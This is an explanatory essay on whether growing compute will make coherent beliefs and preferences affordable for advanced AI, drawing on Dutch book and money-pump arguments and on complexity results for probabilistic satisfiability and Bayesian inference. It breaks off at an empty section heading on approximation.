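# Will more computing power make coherence affordable for advanced AI?

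## What does it mean for an AI to be coherent, and what does coherence cost?

In decision theory and the philosophy of probability, an agent is coherent when its beliefs fit together and its preferences do too. An agent is anything that holds beliefs and chooses between options, so a person, a company or an AI system can be more or less coherent. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed the classic account of coherent beliefs in works published in 1931 and 1937, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern did the same for preferences in the 1940s. Researchers who study AI risk later used the idea to try to predict how very capable systems will behave, whatever task they are given.

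An agent with many beliefs needs a lot of computation to keep them all consistent, but an agent with inconsistent beliefs can lose money, be less accurate or fail to achieve its goals. Computing power is getting cheaper and AI systems are using more of it, which raises the question of whether the computation will become cheap enough, compared with these losses, to make coherence worthwhile for advanced AI.

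### Credences and Dutch books

A credence is the probability an agent assigns to a statement. In an example from Pettigrew's *The Dutch Book Arguments*, someone who is 20% confident that they switched off the gas has a credence of 0.2 in that statement. An agent's credence in one statement can limit what its credence in another should be. It shouldn't be more confident that the sea will rise by over two metres this century than that it will rise by over one, because a rise of over two metres is also a rise of over one.

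Three axioms of probability capture these constraints. No credence is below 0. A logical truth has credence 1. If two statements cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of their credences. Credences that satisfy the axioms fit a single probability distribution, and de Finetti called them "coherent".

The usual argument for obeying the axioms is that an agent who violates them will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. An agent with a credence of 0.6 in a statement should regard 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true, since a 0.6 chance of gaining 40 cents balances a 0.4 chance of losing 60. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.6 that each of two candidates will win an election that only one person can win. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket on each, spending $1.20 on two tickets of which at most one can pay.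 If either candidate wins, the agent loses 20 cents, and if a third candidate wins, it loses the whole $1.20.

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable by the agent's own credences, that together lose whatever happens. An exploiter is anyone, or any process, that profits from an agent's incoherence. Agents can be exploited when their credences are too low as well as when they are too high. An agent with a credence of 0.4 in heads and 0.4 in tails will sell a ticket that pays a dollar on heads and another that pays a dollar on tails for 80 cents in total, and then owe a dollar however the coin lands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that there is a Dutch book against any betting odds that break the probability axioms, and that Lehman and Kemeny independently proved in 1955 that there is none against odds that obey them, given suitable limits on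 the bets allowed.

Most incoherence is harder to see than two numbers that add up to 1.2. Yudkowsky's 2017 introduction, *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, has an example with three prices that can be adapted to a shipping firm. The firm has a credence of 0.6 that a port strike will happen, 0.7 that its cargo will be late if there is a strike, and 0.2 that there will be both a strike and late cargo. The first two credences imply that the third should be 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. An exploiter can use tickets that pay $1 if the bet comes true. He sells the firm ten tickets on a strike at $0.60 each and ten on late cargo given a strike at $0.70 each, refunding the second ten if there is no strike. He also buys ten tickets from the firm on both events happening, at $0.20 each. The exploiter gains $4 if there is no strike and $1 if there is one, whether or not the cargo is late. None of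 the three credences looks odd by itself, so the firm can find the fault only by comparing all of them.

### Preferences and money pumps

An agent's preferences are coherent when they fit a single utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is, and the agent maximizes expected utility. To do this, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome an action might have by that outcome's probability, adds up the results, and chooses the action with the highest total.

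The simplest incoherent preferences are circular. *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on Arbital, a website explaining mathematics and AI alignment, describes an agent that prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. The agent will pay $50 for a taxi each time it can move to a city it likes better. Starting in Berkeley, it rides to San Francisco, then to San Jose, then back to Berkeley. It has spent $150 to end up where it began, and it would pay to make the same trip again. No utility function fits these preferences, because Berkeley would need a higher utility than itself.

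A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable by the agent's own preferences, that leaves it worse off by those same preferences. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* adds the condition that a convincing pump must work on an agent who knows in advance what offers are coming. Losing to someone better informed doesn't necessarily show a fault in the agent's preferences.

Preferences can also be incoherent without being circular. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Yet the second choice is just the first preceded by a coin flip that may cancel both options. Yudkowsky shows how to make money from this inconsistency. Before the flip, a person with both preferences will pay a penny to switch from the $1 million option to the $5 million gamble. If the flip goes well, they will pay another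 penny to switch back, losing two cents in a decision with millions of dollars at stake.

### Coherence, accuracy and other senses of the word

A coherent agent can be badly wrong. Suppose two forecasters work in a city where it rains on half of all days. The first always assigns 0.1 to rain and 0.9 to no rain. Her credences add up to 1, so nobody can make a Dutch book against her, but she will sell for 10 cents a rain ticket that is worth 50 cents on average. The second assigns 0.52 to rain and 0.50 to no rain. An exploiter who knows nothing about the weather can take 2 cents from him every day with certainty, but he still does much better than she does against anyone who knows the climate. Coherence restricts how an agent's credences relate to each other. It doesn't determine whether those credences are accurate or which goals the agent has. The taxi passenger, for example, would stop circling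 after settling on any consistent ranking of the three cities.

Some recent AI research uses "coherence" differently. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same task many times and measured what share of their error came from variation between attempts. They call this share error-incoherence. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores zero, and *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that a rock is extremely coherent by this definition. A model could also give the same answers every time while assigning probability 0.6 to each of two mutually exclusive outcomes, so low error-incoherence does not show that a model's credences are coherent.

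In an earlier experiment, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) asked scientists to rank animals, people, organisations and AI models by how well a single fixed utility function could explain their behaviour. This question is closer to the decision-theoretic sense of coherence, but the scientists' rankings differed widely, and he suspected that they had understood the question in different ways.

### Why coherence matters for AI

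The argument for expecting advanced AI to be coherent is that incoherent agents lose things they value, so a process that makes an agent better at getting what it values should remove the incoherence. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) argued that rivals in a market have an incentive to find an agent's irrationalities and take money from it, and that natural selection works in a similar way on animals. He said that both pressures act only on faults that some competitor is currently exploiting, while an AI that can examine and rewrite its own design would look for every possible weakness, including those that nobody has exploited yet.

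Arbital's version of the argument doesn't require the AI to rewrite itself. Programmers who see their system wasting money on taxis will correct it, and training that rewards results will favour a system that stays put. Neither correction requires a theorem about coherence. The article concludes that people should not expect to predict any large, specific incoherence in a very capable agent, since the agent can easily remove whatever a human can easily foresee. If that is right, anyone forecasting such a system's behaviour should treat it as having consistent goals and beliefs.

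Critics dispute that an agent that avoids sure losses must maximize expected utility. Even Gustafsson, who defends most of the argument, finds something close to a money pump, rather than a true one, for one of expected utility theory's four axioms. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), argued that the pressure toward coherence exists but may be too weak to matter in many cases. An agent will correct incoherent preferences only if it can detect the flaw, the realistic chance of loss is large enough to make the flaw a priority, it wants to avoid the loss, and it can change its own preferences.

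Those who make the argument also attach a condition about resources. Omohundro's AI removes its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources", and in Arbital's version, optimization removes them where doing so takes a reasonable amount of computation.

### Maintenance cost, tolerance loss and the cost ratio

An agent has to do more reasoning to remove an incoherence. In an example from Arbital, an agent asked how likely a difficult theorem is to be true may answer 0.5. Asked how likely it is that the theorem and a certain lemma are both true, it may answer 0.7, because the lemma points the way to a proof. These answers are incoherent, because the probability that both are true cannot exceed the probability that the theorem is true. Yet the agent learned nothing new about the outside world between the two questions. To avoid the incoherence, it would have had to think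 of the lemma itself before answering the first question.

The maintenance cost of an incoherence is the compute needed to find and remove it, and the price of that compute. The tolerance loss is the expected loss from leaving it in place. This is usually much smaller than the worst possible loss, because the "sure loss" in a Dutch book happens only if someone offers the bets and the agent accepts them. The exploiter also has to find the incoherence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites cases in which making the book would require knowing a very complicated logical truth.

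The cost ratio is the maintenance cost divided by the tolerance loss. When it is below 1, removing the incoherence is worth the cost. Suppose the taxi passenger would ride the full loop at most once, losing $150, and could find and break its circle of preferences with $1 of compute. If the chance of that ride is one in a thousand, the tolerance loss is 15 cents and the ratio is about 6.7, so the passenger should leave the circle alone. If the chance is one in fifty, the tolerance loss is $3 and the ratio is a third, so it should break the circle.

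Both halves of the fraction move as AI develops. Cheaper compute lowers the maintenance cost: at half the price, the ratio of 6.7 becomes 3.3. More beliefs raise it. An agent that checks its beliefs only in pairs has 499,500 pairs to check with 1,000 beliefs and 1,999,000 with 2,000, so if its beliefs double while the price of compute halves, the bill for checking still doubles. (Checking in pairs would not even have caught the shipping firm's mistake.)

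The tolerance loss also tends to grow as AI becomes more capable. Hägele and colleagues note that people entrust more capable AI with more consequential tasks, and a passenger whose rides cost $5,000 instead of $50 loses a hundred times as much on each circuit. Opponents become more skilled too, and an incoherence that no human trader would have noticed may be plain to another AI. Higher stakes and better opponents both lower the ratio, making coherence more worthwhile without reducing the computation it requires.

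### Two opposed views

One view holds that coherence is less difficult than people think. The pessimism rests largely on worst-case hardness, meaning proofs that no known method is fast on every instance of a problem. These proofs don't establish how many instances are hard. Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, which argues that computational complexity won't keep AI weak, lists ways around the hard cases: an agent can use methods that work well on typical cases, accept a very nearly right answer, specialize in the kind of input it actually receives, change its surroundings so that the hard problem never comes up, or use more compute. For example, finding the shortest route through many cities is a standard hard problem, and logistics companies routinely deal with it. The blog post *10 quick takes about AGI* applies the same reasoning to the claim that ideal utility maximization is intractable: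 a particular instance may have a regularity to exploit, or the agent may find a way to avoid solving it. On this view, more compute and better methods will make an agent coherent where coherence matters.

The other view holds that an agent moves further from full coherence as it improves, because its model of the world grows and more inconsistencies are left in it. Each statement added to the model has to agree with all those already there. A complete probability distribution over ten yes-or-no statements covers 1,024 combinations of answers, and one over thirty covers more than a billion. An agent that gains compute also learns more and takes on harder problems, which bring new beliefs, instead of using all the extra compute to make its old beliefs consistent. Yudkowsky, who thinks that a powerful AI will look coherent to human observers, grants that in complicated problems perfect coherence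 is "usually impossible to compute". Sohl-Dickstein makes a parallel argument about goals. He writes that acting only in pursuit of one well-defined goal is an extremely strong constraint on a system, and that it should become harder to satisfy as the system grows more intelligent and therefore more complex.

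## How hard is it to keep beliefs coherent in the worst case?

The shipping firm could have found its mistake by comparing three credences. An agent with thousands of credences would have to search much longer. George Boole posed a version of this problem in 1854, when he asked how to calculate the probability of an event from the probabilities of other events connected with it. Computer scientists took it up in the 1980s. In the worst case, the work required by every known method grows exponentially with the number of beliefs.

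### How computer scientists measure difficulty

Computer scientists study how the number of steps a method needs grows with the size of the problem. Stenseke's *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) illustrates this with a salad bar. Ingredients that taste good alone can taste awful together, so a customer who wants the best salad has to consider every combination. Thirty ingredients allow 1,073,741,823 salads, which would take 34 years to imagine at one per second. A customer who could imagine a billion per second would need 13 days for 50 ingredients and about 37 years for 60. (The paper mistakenly gives 37 billion years for 60.) Every ten extra ingredients multiply the number of salads by about a thousand.

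A problem belongs to the class P if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. Computer scientists regard these problems as feasible to solve.

The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that anyone can check quickly. The standard example is satisfiability, the question of whether a list of conditions can all hold at once. Suppose a host wants Ann or Ben to come to dinner, and doesn't want Ben and Cal to come together. The guest list "Ann alone" meets both conditions, so it proves that the answer is yes. With 300 guests and a thousand conditions, checking a proposed guest list would still take only a moment, but nobody knows a method that always quickly finds a list that meets all the conditions when one exists.

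A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem in NP. To prove that a new problem is NP-hard, a computer scientist can give a reduction, which is a way to quickly translate every satisfiability problem into the new problem. Anyone with a fast method for the new problem could then solve satisfiability quickly too. A problem that is both NP-hard and in NP is NP-complete. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for these problems, but nobody has proved it.

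Two more classes matter for coherence. The class coNP contains yes-or-no problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. One example is whether every possible guest list breaks one of the host's conditions. A single acceptable list proves that the answer is no, but proving a "yes" may require going through all the lists. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains counting problems, such as how many guest lists are acceptable. Counting them is at least as hard as finding out whether there are any.

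### Checking a set of credences

A world is an assignment of true or false to every basic statement, so n basic statements have 2ⁿ worlds. Credences are coherent, and so safe from Dutch books, exactly when some probability distribution over the worlds gives every statement a probability equal to its credence.

*Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger 2019) gives the example of a doctor who is certain that a disease requires at least two of three genes, but finds each gene in only 60% of her patients. Each belief looks reasonable on its own, but together they imply that patients have 1.8 of the genes on average even though every patient has at least two. An exploiter can buy a ticket on each gene from the doctor for 60 cents, which pays $1 if the patient has that gene. He can also sell her a ticket on each pair of genes for $1, which pays $1 if the patient has at least one of the pair. She thinks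 this price is fair because she is certain that all three pair tickets will pay. She loses 20 cents if the patient has one or two of the genes, and $1.20 if the patient has none or all three. She could make her credences coherent by raising each 60% to two thirds, which is consistent with giving a probability of one third to each of the three cases in which the patient has exactly two genes.

Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved in *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (1988) that deciding whether a set of credences is coherent is NP-complete. The problem is NP-hard because it includes the satisfiability problem as a special case. An agent with a credence of 1 in every statement on a list is coherent only if all the statements can be true together, and checking this is the satisfiability problem.

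Georgakopoulos and his co-authors also showed that the problem stays NP-complete when each statement joins at most two basic statements (or their negations) with an "or", even though satisfiability is easy for statements that short. Their proof uses another NP-complete problem, colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbours match. Suppose that, for each country, an agent has a credence of one third that it is red, one third that it is green and one third that it is blue. The agent is also certain that no country has two colours and that no two neighbours share one. Since the three credences for each country add up to 1, each country has exactly one colour in every world with a positive probability, so any such world is a correct colouring of the map. Conversely, rotating the colours in a correct colouring produces two more, and giving each of the three a probability of one third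 produces the agent's credences. The agent is therefore coherent exactly when the map can be coloured correctly. For a map with 50 countries and 120 borders, checking this involves 660 credences, each of which looks reasonable on its own.

Conditional credences, like the firm's credence that its cargo will be late if there is a strike, can make the problem harder. It stays NP-complete for simple kinds of conditional credence. But Finger notes that when a single constraint can combine credences conditional on different events, the problem moves to a class called PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is harder still.

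Software checks coherence without listing all the worlds. The method Finger describes starts with a handful of worlds and finds the probabilities that come closest to matching the credences. It then searches for another world that would improve the match, adds it, and repeats. The credences are coherent if the match becomes exact, and incoherent if it is still inexact when no other world would improve it. Each search is a satisfiability problem, so the number and difficulty of these searches determine most of the computation the agent needs to maintain coherence.

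### What the agent and the exploiter can prove

A coherent agent can prove that it is coherent with a short list of possible worlds and their probabilities, called a certificate. If the agent has m credences, the list never needs more than m + 1 worlds. The probabilities must satisfy m + 1 linear equations, one for each credence and one requiring them to sum to 1. If any set of probabilities satisfies these equations, then so does one with at most m + 1 non-zero probabilities. Suppose the agent has 1,000 credences about 300 basic statements. There are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ worlds, but a list of at most 1,001 is enough to show that the credences are coherent. Anyone can check the list by adding up the probabilities of the worlds in which each statement is true and comparing the total with the agent's credence.

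An exploiter with a Dutch book has no such certificate in general. He has to show that the agent loses in all 2³⁰⁰ worlds, while the agent can refute him by naming one world in which it breaks even. Checking a proposed Dutch book is therefore a coNP problem.

Fortnow, Kilian and colleagues (2003), in *Betting Boolean-Style*, studied this from the exploiter's side. In their setup, an auctioneer receives offers to bet on any logical combination of events and wants to accept a set of them that cannot lose him money. They proved that deciding whether such a set exists is coNP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in coNP.

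Their proof can be adapted to the example of the two election candidates. For any satisfiability problem, such as a long list of dinner conditions, we can construct two statements that could each be true alone, but can both be true only if some guest list meets all the conditions. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in each. If no guest list works, the exploiter can sell the agent both tickets for $1.20, and at most one will pay. If some guest list works, the credences are coherent and there is no Dutch book. The exploiter cannot tell which situation he is in without solving the problem.

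The exploiter's problem is harder if the agent takes each bet whole or not at all. Fortnow and colleagues proved that it then belongs with a group of problems for which neither a "yes" nor a "no" answer is likely to have a short proof. Even an exploiter who has found a promising set of bets may have no quick way to check whether it guarantees a profit.

In *Arbitrage Opportunities Correspond to Probability Inequality Identities*, Doty (2026) used computer-checked proofs to show exactly what an exploiter has to establish to be sure of a profit. In his example, each ticket pays $1 if its event happens. An exploiter can buy a ticket on the NASDAQ rising for 40 cents and one on the S&P 500 rising for 50 cents. He can also sell a ticket on both rising for 30 cents and one on either rising for 70 cents. Buying a ticket on an event for 40 cents has the same effect as selling a ticket against it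 for 60 cents, so he has in effect sold four tickets for $2.10. He is sure of a profit if no more than two of them can pay at once. Exactly two pay in every case, so he makes 10 cents whatever happens. In general, he has to find the largest number of statements on a list that can be true together. This problem, known as MaxSAT, is NP-hard.

The asymmetry only concerns proof. An agent still has to find its certificate, which is hard, and an agent that suspects it is incoherent has to rule out every possible certificate, just as the exploiter does. The exploiter also doesn't need a proof to make money. He may accept a set of bets that loses him money in one world out of a billion.

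### Computing credences from a model

An agent can avoid comparing its credences with each other by computing them all from one model. The usual choice is a Bayesian network, which lists, for each variable, the other variables that directly influence it and the probability of each of its values given the values of those variables. In a network for the shipping firm, a strike would influence whether the cargo is late, and late cargo would influence whether the firm pays a penalty. A network describes a single probability distribution, so credences computed exactly from it are coherent. The agent still has to compute them, which is called probabilistic inference.

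Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. The reduction from satisfiability has four steps:

1. For each guest, add a variable that is true if the guest comes, and give it a probability of one half, independent of the others.
2. For each of the host's conditions, add a variable that is true exactly when the condition holds.
3. Add a final variable that is true exactly when all the conditions hold. (If there are many conditions, combine them two at a time, so that no variable depends on more than two others at this stage.)
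4. Ask for the probability that the final variable is true.

With n guests, each possible guest list has a probability of 1 in 2ⁿ, so the probability that a list is acceptable is the number of acceptable lists divided by 2ⁿ. With Ann, Ben and Cal, there are eight possible lists. Four are acceptable (Ann alone, Ben alone, Ann with Ben, and Ann with Cal), so the probability is 0.5. A probability above zero means that at least one list meets all the host's conditions, so a fast method for exact inference would also solve satisfiability quickly.

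Exact inference is also #P-hard, as Dan Roth established in 1996. Multiplying the answer from the same network by 2ⁿ gives the number of acceptable lists, so exact inference is at least as hard as counting them.

An approximate answer may be good enough for most purposes, and is sometimes easy to get. To estimate the probability of the final variable, an agent can flip a coin for each guest, check the conditions, and repeat 10,000 times. The share of runs that meet the conditions will usually be within 0.01 of the true probability, however large the network is. But the agent cannot use this method to find out whether the true probability is exactly zero, and an error of 0.01 makes the estimate useless if the true probability is one in a billion.

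Evidence makes even rough approximation hard. Suppose the agent learns that all the conditions hold and wants to know how probable it is that Ann comes. If it simulates guest lists as before, it has to throw away every list that breaks a condition, which may be nearly all of them. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximation with evidence is NP-hard. Suppose a fast method always had an error of less than one half. If its estimate for Ann is above one half, the true probability cannot be zero, so at least one acceptable list includes her, and the agent writes her name down. Otherwise the true probability cannot be 1, so at least one acceptable list leaves her out, and the agent crosses her off. The agent then does the same for Ben with Ann's answer fixed, and so on. This finds an acceptable list whenever there is one, so the fast method would also solve satisfiability quickly.

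Dagum and Luby (1997) state in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* that this result holds only if the network is allowed to contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. The dinner network does, because a condition is certain to fail if the wrong guests come. Dagum and Horvitz (2013), in *Reformulating Inference Problems Through Selective Conditioning*, describe simulation methods whose running time depends on how strongly the variables influence each other. A variable whose probability of being true ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, depending on the variables that influence it, multiplies the limit on the running time by about 26. A variable with a range of 0.01 to 0.99 multiplies it by about 9 × 10¹⁵. Even with the narrower range, ten variables together multiply the limit by about 10¹⁴.

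### What more compute buys

How much computation exact inference takes depends mostly on how the variables are linked. The standard method, the junction tree, sorts the variables into overlapping groups and builds a table for each group with one entry per combination of values. A group of 21 yes-or-no variables needs a table with 2²¹ entries, or about two million.

Treewidth measures how large these groups have to be. To find it, we draw the variables as points and link those that directly depend on each other or directly influence the same variable. We then add links until every loop of four or more points has a shortcut across it. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group in which every point is linked to every other, when the added links are chosen to keep that group as small as possible. A simple chain has a treewidth of 1, and a square grid with 20 variables on each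 side has a treewidth of 20.

Exact inference over n yes-or-no variables with treewidth w takes about n × 2^(w+1) steps. The table below gives the running time for 1,000 variables on a machine that performs a trillion steps per second and on one a thousand times faster.

| Treewidth | Steps | Time at a trillion steps per second | Time with 1,000 times more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 billion | 0.002 seconds | 0.000002 seconds |
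| 30 | 2 trillion | 2 seconds | 0.002 seconds |
| 40 | 2 quadrillion | 37 minutes | 2 seconds |
| 50 | 2 quintillion | 26 days | 38 minutes |
| 60 | 2 sextillion | 73 years | 27 days |

Doubling the compute lets the agent handle one more unit of treewidth in the same time. Ten times more compute adds about 3.3 units, a thousand times more about 10, and a million times more about 20. On a square grid, an agent whose limit is 20 variables on each side could manage about 29 with a thousand times more compute.

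Extra variables need much less compute than extra links. With a fixed treewidth, a thousand times more compute lets the agent handle a thousand times more variables. If an AI's new beliefs attach to its old ones in simple chains, the compute needed to maintain them all grows only in proportion to the number of beliefs. If each improvement in its knowledge adds one unit of treewidth, the compute needed doubles each time, so the price of compute has to halve to keep the total cost the same. Without cheaper compute, the tolerance loss would have to double too for the cost ratio to stay below 1.

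Another method might be faster than the junction tree, but probably not by enough to make inference easy when the treewidth is high. In *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models*, Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha (2012) proved that for any pattern of links, some choice of probabilities makes the time grow faster than any fixed power of the treewidth. The proof assumes a conjecture about graphs and a slightly stronger version of the belief that NP-complete problems have no fast methods. It leaves open whether the time has to double with each unit of treewidth. For patterns that can be drawn on paper without crossing lines, they proved, under a still stronger assumption, that the time must grow at least exponentially in the square root of the treewidth. If a method matched that lower bound, extra compute would help more than the table suggests.

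### Limits of the theorems

These theorems are about how the work grows as problems get larger, so they don't show that any particular problem of a fixed size is hard. A computer can go through all the worlds for 30 basic statements in seconds. Most cases may still be easy. Fortnow and colleagues point out that companies sell software for Bayesian inference that works reasonably well in many applications, but that all the computers in the world couldn't solve some cases even if they ran for the lifetime of the universe.

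An agent may also be able to act well without knowing the probabilities. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, a note from a Princeton research group, describes distributions from which a computer can quickly draw random samples even though it cannot quickly calculate their probabilities. An agent could use such samples to see which outcomes are typical and choose an action that does well in most of them.

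The theorems also don't establish that coherence by itself takes a lot of computation. An agent could pick a single world and give a credence of 1 to everything true in it and 0 to everything false. It could evaluate any statement almost instantly, and nobody could make a Dutch book against it, although it would be extremely overconfident. It could do better by drawing 1,000 worlds at random and setting its credence in each statement to the share of those worlds in which the statement is true. These credences would also be coherent and quick to compute. The difficulty starts when the agent has to respect something it already knows. If it is certain that a long list of conditions holds, it can only use worlds in which they all hold, and finding even one such world means solving a satisfiability problem.

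## Are the cases an AI actually meets easier than the worst case?

An engineer who checks a computer chip for design errors also has to solve a satisfiability problem. The engineer must find out whether any combination of inputs makes the chip give a wrong output, and each component adds a few conditions to the problem. *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* (2017) notes that programs called satisfiability solvers routinely solve real problems with millions of variables and conditions, even though satisfiability is NP-complete. If keeping an AI's beliefs coherent is usually more like checking a chip than like the worst case, it may be feasible despite the hardness proofs.

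### Why solvers do so well

Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. The solver guesses whether one guest comes, works out what follows from the conditions, and guesses again. Suppose Ann will come only if Dan does, Finn always comes if Dan and Eve both do, and Finn won't come if Ann does. If the solver guesses that Ann and Eve both come, then Dan must come, so Finn must too, which conflicts with Ann coming. The solver traces the conflict back to its two guesses and adds a new condition, that Ann and Eve cannot both come. This rules out a quarter of all possible guest lists, however many guests there are.

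Some researchers think solvers can handle everything that comes up in practice. *SAT Solvers* (2009), a blog post by the computer scientist Richard Lipton, describes a workshop on the subject. Ed Clarke, a Turing Award winner who spent three decades on methods for verifying hardware, and others there said their solvers easily handle all the satisfiability problems that arise naturally. Gwern makes a similar point about finding the shortest route through many cities. Computers have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible.

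The comparison with routes is imperfect because a route that is 0.05% too long is still valid, while credences that are off by 0.05% may be open to a Dutch book. The exploiter's guaranteed profit will be small, though.

These successes also depend on nobody trying to make the problem hard. Malik and Zhang (2009) write that solvers exploit the non-adversarial nature of practical problems. Many problems built to test solvers are much smaller than the industrial ones but still very hard. Gwern gives the example of Quicksort, a sorting method that is usually faster than its rival, merge sort. An attacker who chooses the list can force Quicksort to take a number of steps proportional to the square of the list's length. For a million items, that is about 50,000 times more work than usual.

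### Where random problems become hard

Most randomly generated problems are easy too, even though no engineer designed them. Suppose a host has 50 possible guests, and each condition names three of them at random, such as "Ann comes, or Ben stays away, or Cal comes". Each condition rules out one guest list in eight. With 100 conditions, an average of about 1.8 billion lists remain, so a solver quickly finds one. With 300 conditions, an average of 0.0045 lists remain, and most guesses soon lead to a contradiction. With about 215 conditions, roughly half of the problems have an acceptable list, and the solver may have to search for a long time to find out whether one exists.

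*The SAT Phase Transition* (Gent and Walsh) found this easy-hard-easy pattern in several classes of random problem. The hardest problems were at the critical point where the answer changes from almost always yes to almost always no, which is at about 4.3 conditions per variable when each condition involves three variables. *2+ P-SAT* (Monasson, Zecchina and colleagues) reports that methods that often find exact solutions elsewhere fail badly at such boundaries, where the computation needed to solve even a typical problem can grow exponentially with its size.

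In *Probabilistic Satisfiability: Logic-based Algorithms and Phase Transition*, Finger and De Bona (2011) tested whether checking credences for coherence follows the same pattern. Each test problem gave an agent random conditions it was certain of and some statements in which it had a credence between 0 and 1. In problems with 150 basic statements and 12 uncertain credences, the answer changed from coherent to incoherent at about 3.9 conditions per basic statement. Far from this point, their program was fast. It took 0.76 seconds to show that an agent with 50 uncertain credences and 400 conditions was coherent, and 29.4 seconds to show that one with 100 uncertain credences and 800 conditions was not.

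These results are encouraging, but the problems were tiny compared with everything an AI believes. The easy cases were also easy only with a good method. When Finger and De Bona ran an older method on smaller problems, it took much longer and had no easy-hard-easy pattern. They also expected the critical point to move towards fewer conditions as the number of uncertain credences grows, so an agent with many uncertain credences would reach the hard region with fewer certain beliefs.

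Real problems may not resemble random ones. *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) translates the question of whether probabilities assigned to a game's equilibria are coherent into probabilistic satisfiability. It predicts that many of the resulting problems will be easy, because most random ones are. But *Phase Transition and Network Structure in Realistic SAT Problems* (2013) found that the critical points of more realistic satisfiability problems differ significantly from those of uniformly random ones. The point where random problems become hard is therefore a poor guide to where an agent's problems do.

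We have less reason to be optimistic about computing exact probabilities, which requires counting the acceptable lists instead of finding just one. *What makes a phase transition* (2010) presents evidence that the difficulty of counting solutions has nothing like a phase transition. *Phase Transitions of PP-Complete Satisfiability Problems* (Bailey et al., 2001) reports a peak in difficulty at about 2.5 conditions per variable, but only for the simpler question of whether the number of solutions reaches a certain threshold. For 50 guests, that threshold would be about 34 million lists.

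### A medical network

The Quick Medical Reference network (QMR-DT) is a more realistic test of inference. It links about 600 diseases to about 4,000 findings, such as symptoms and test results. A doctor enters a patient's findings to learn the probability of each disease. In *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network*, Jaakkola and Jordan (1999) tested methods for computing these probabilities on 48 cases from conferences where doctors discuss difficult diagnoses, using a 433 MHz computer.

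In the network, each disease that a patient has may independently cause a finding. Suppose flu causes a fever 80% of the time and malaria 90% of the time. A patient with both, and no other possible cause, has a 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 chance of having no fever. This product has one factor for each disease, so when a patient has no fever, the agent can update its credence in each disease separately. The chance that the patient has a fever is 1 − 0.02 = 0.98, which doesn't split into one factor for each disease.

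An agent can avoid this difficulty by rewriting the probability in terms of absent findings:

P(fever and cough) = 1 − P(no fever) − P(no cough) + P(neither)

Each term on the right is easy to compute, but the number of terms doubles with every positive finding. Two positive findings give four terms, twenty give about a million, and 36, the median for the conference cases, give about 69 billion. The most complicated case had 61 positive findings, which would give 2.3 quintillion terms.

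David Heckerman published Quickscore, an exact method whose running time roughly doubles with each additional positive finding, in 1989. It could handle about 20 positive findings, enough for only four of the 48 conference cases. Jaakkola and Jordan estimated that it would need an average of 50 years per case. A million times more compute would raise the limit to about 40 findings, enough for more than half of the cases, but the case with 61 findings would still take two million times longer than one at the new limit.

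Even so, Heckerman's Quickscore was much faster than the junction tree method. Most findings in QMR-DT are relevant to many diseases, so the variables are densely linked, and the largest group in the junction tree had a median of 151.5 variables. A table for that many yes-or-no variables would have about 4 × 10⁴⁵ entries. Quickscore is faster because it uses the particular way diseases combine to cause findings, which treewidth does not reflect.

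Jaakkola and Jordan's variational method replaces the hard calculation for some of the positive findings with an easier one. The probability of a positive finding is 1 − e⁻ˣ, where x adds up the contributions of the patient's diseases. A graph of the logarithm of this probability against x is a curve that bends downwards, so every tangent to the curve lies above it. Using a tangent instead of the curve gives an upper limit on the probability, and this limit does split into a separate factor for each disease. The method then does three things:

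1. It replaces every positive finding's curve with a tangent, and adjusts the tangents to make the overall limit as low as possible.
2. It estimates how much accuracy each replacement costs.
3. It goes back to the exact calculation for the findings where the replacement costs the most, and keeps the tangents for the rest.

On the four cases that Quickscore could solve, the exact calculation took an average of 26.9 seconds. The variational method took 0.11 seconds when it treated eight findings exactly. A doctor who looked at the top 23 diseases in its ranking would find all of the 20 most likely ones. If the ranking had used only those eight findings, the doctor would have had to look at more than 50.

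The other cases had no exact answers, so Jaakkola and Jordan compared the variational method with long runs of a random sampling method. They kept only the 24 cases in which two separate runs gave results roughly within the variational method's limits. In these cases, a doctor would need to look at the top 30 diseases in the variational method's ranking to find the 20 most likely. With a faster run of the sampling method, which still took 30 times as long as the variational method, the doctor would need to look at the top 70. But choosing cases this way favours the variational method, and its accuracy on the remaining cases is unknown.

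The method can also give a guaranteed range for the probability of each disease. Across the 48 cases, about a third of these ranges were narrow and nearly half were too wide to be informative. Jaakkola and Jordan attributed much of this to rounding errors in the exact part of the calculation. A doctor with a fast computer could therefore find out which diseases to consider, but often couldn't get a useful guarantee of how probable each one was.

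### Does approximation make inference easy?

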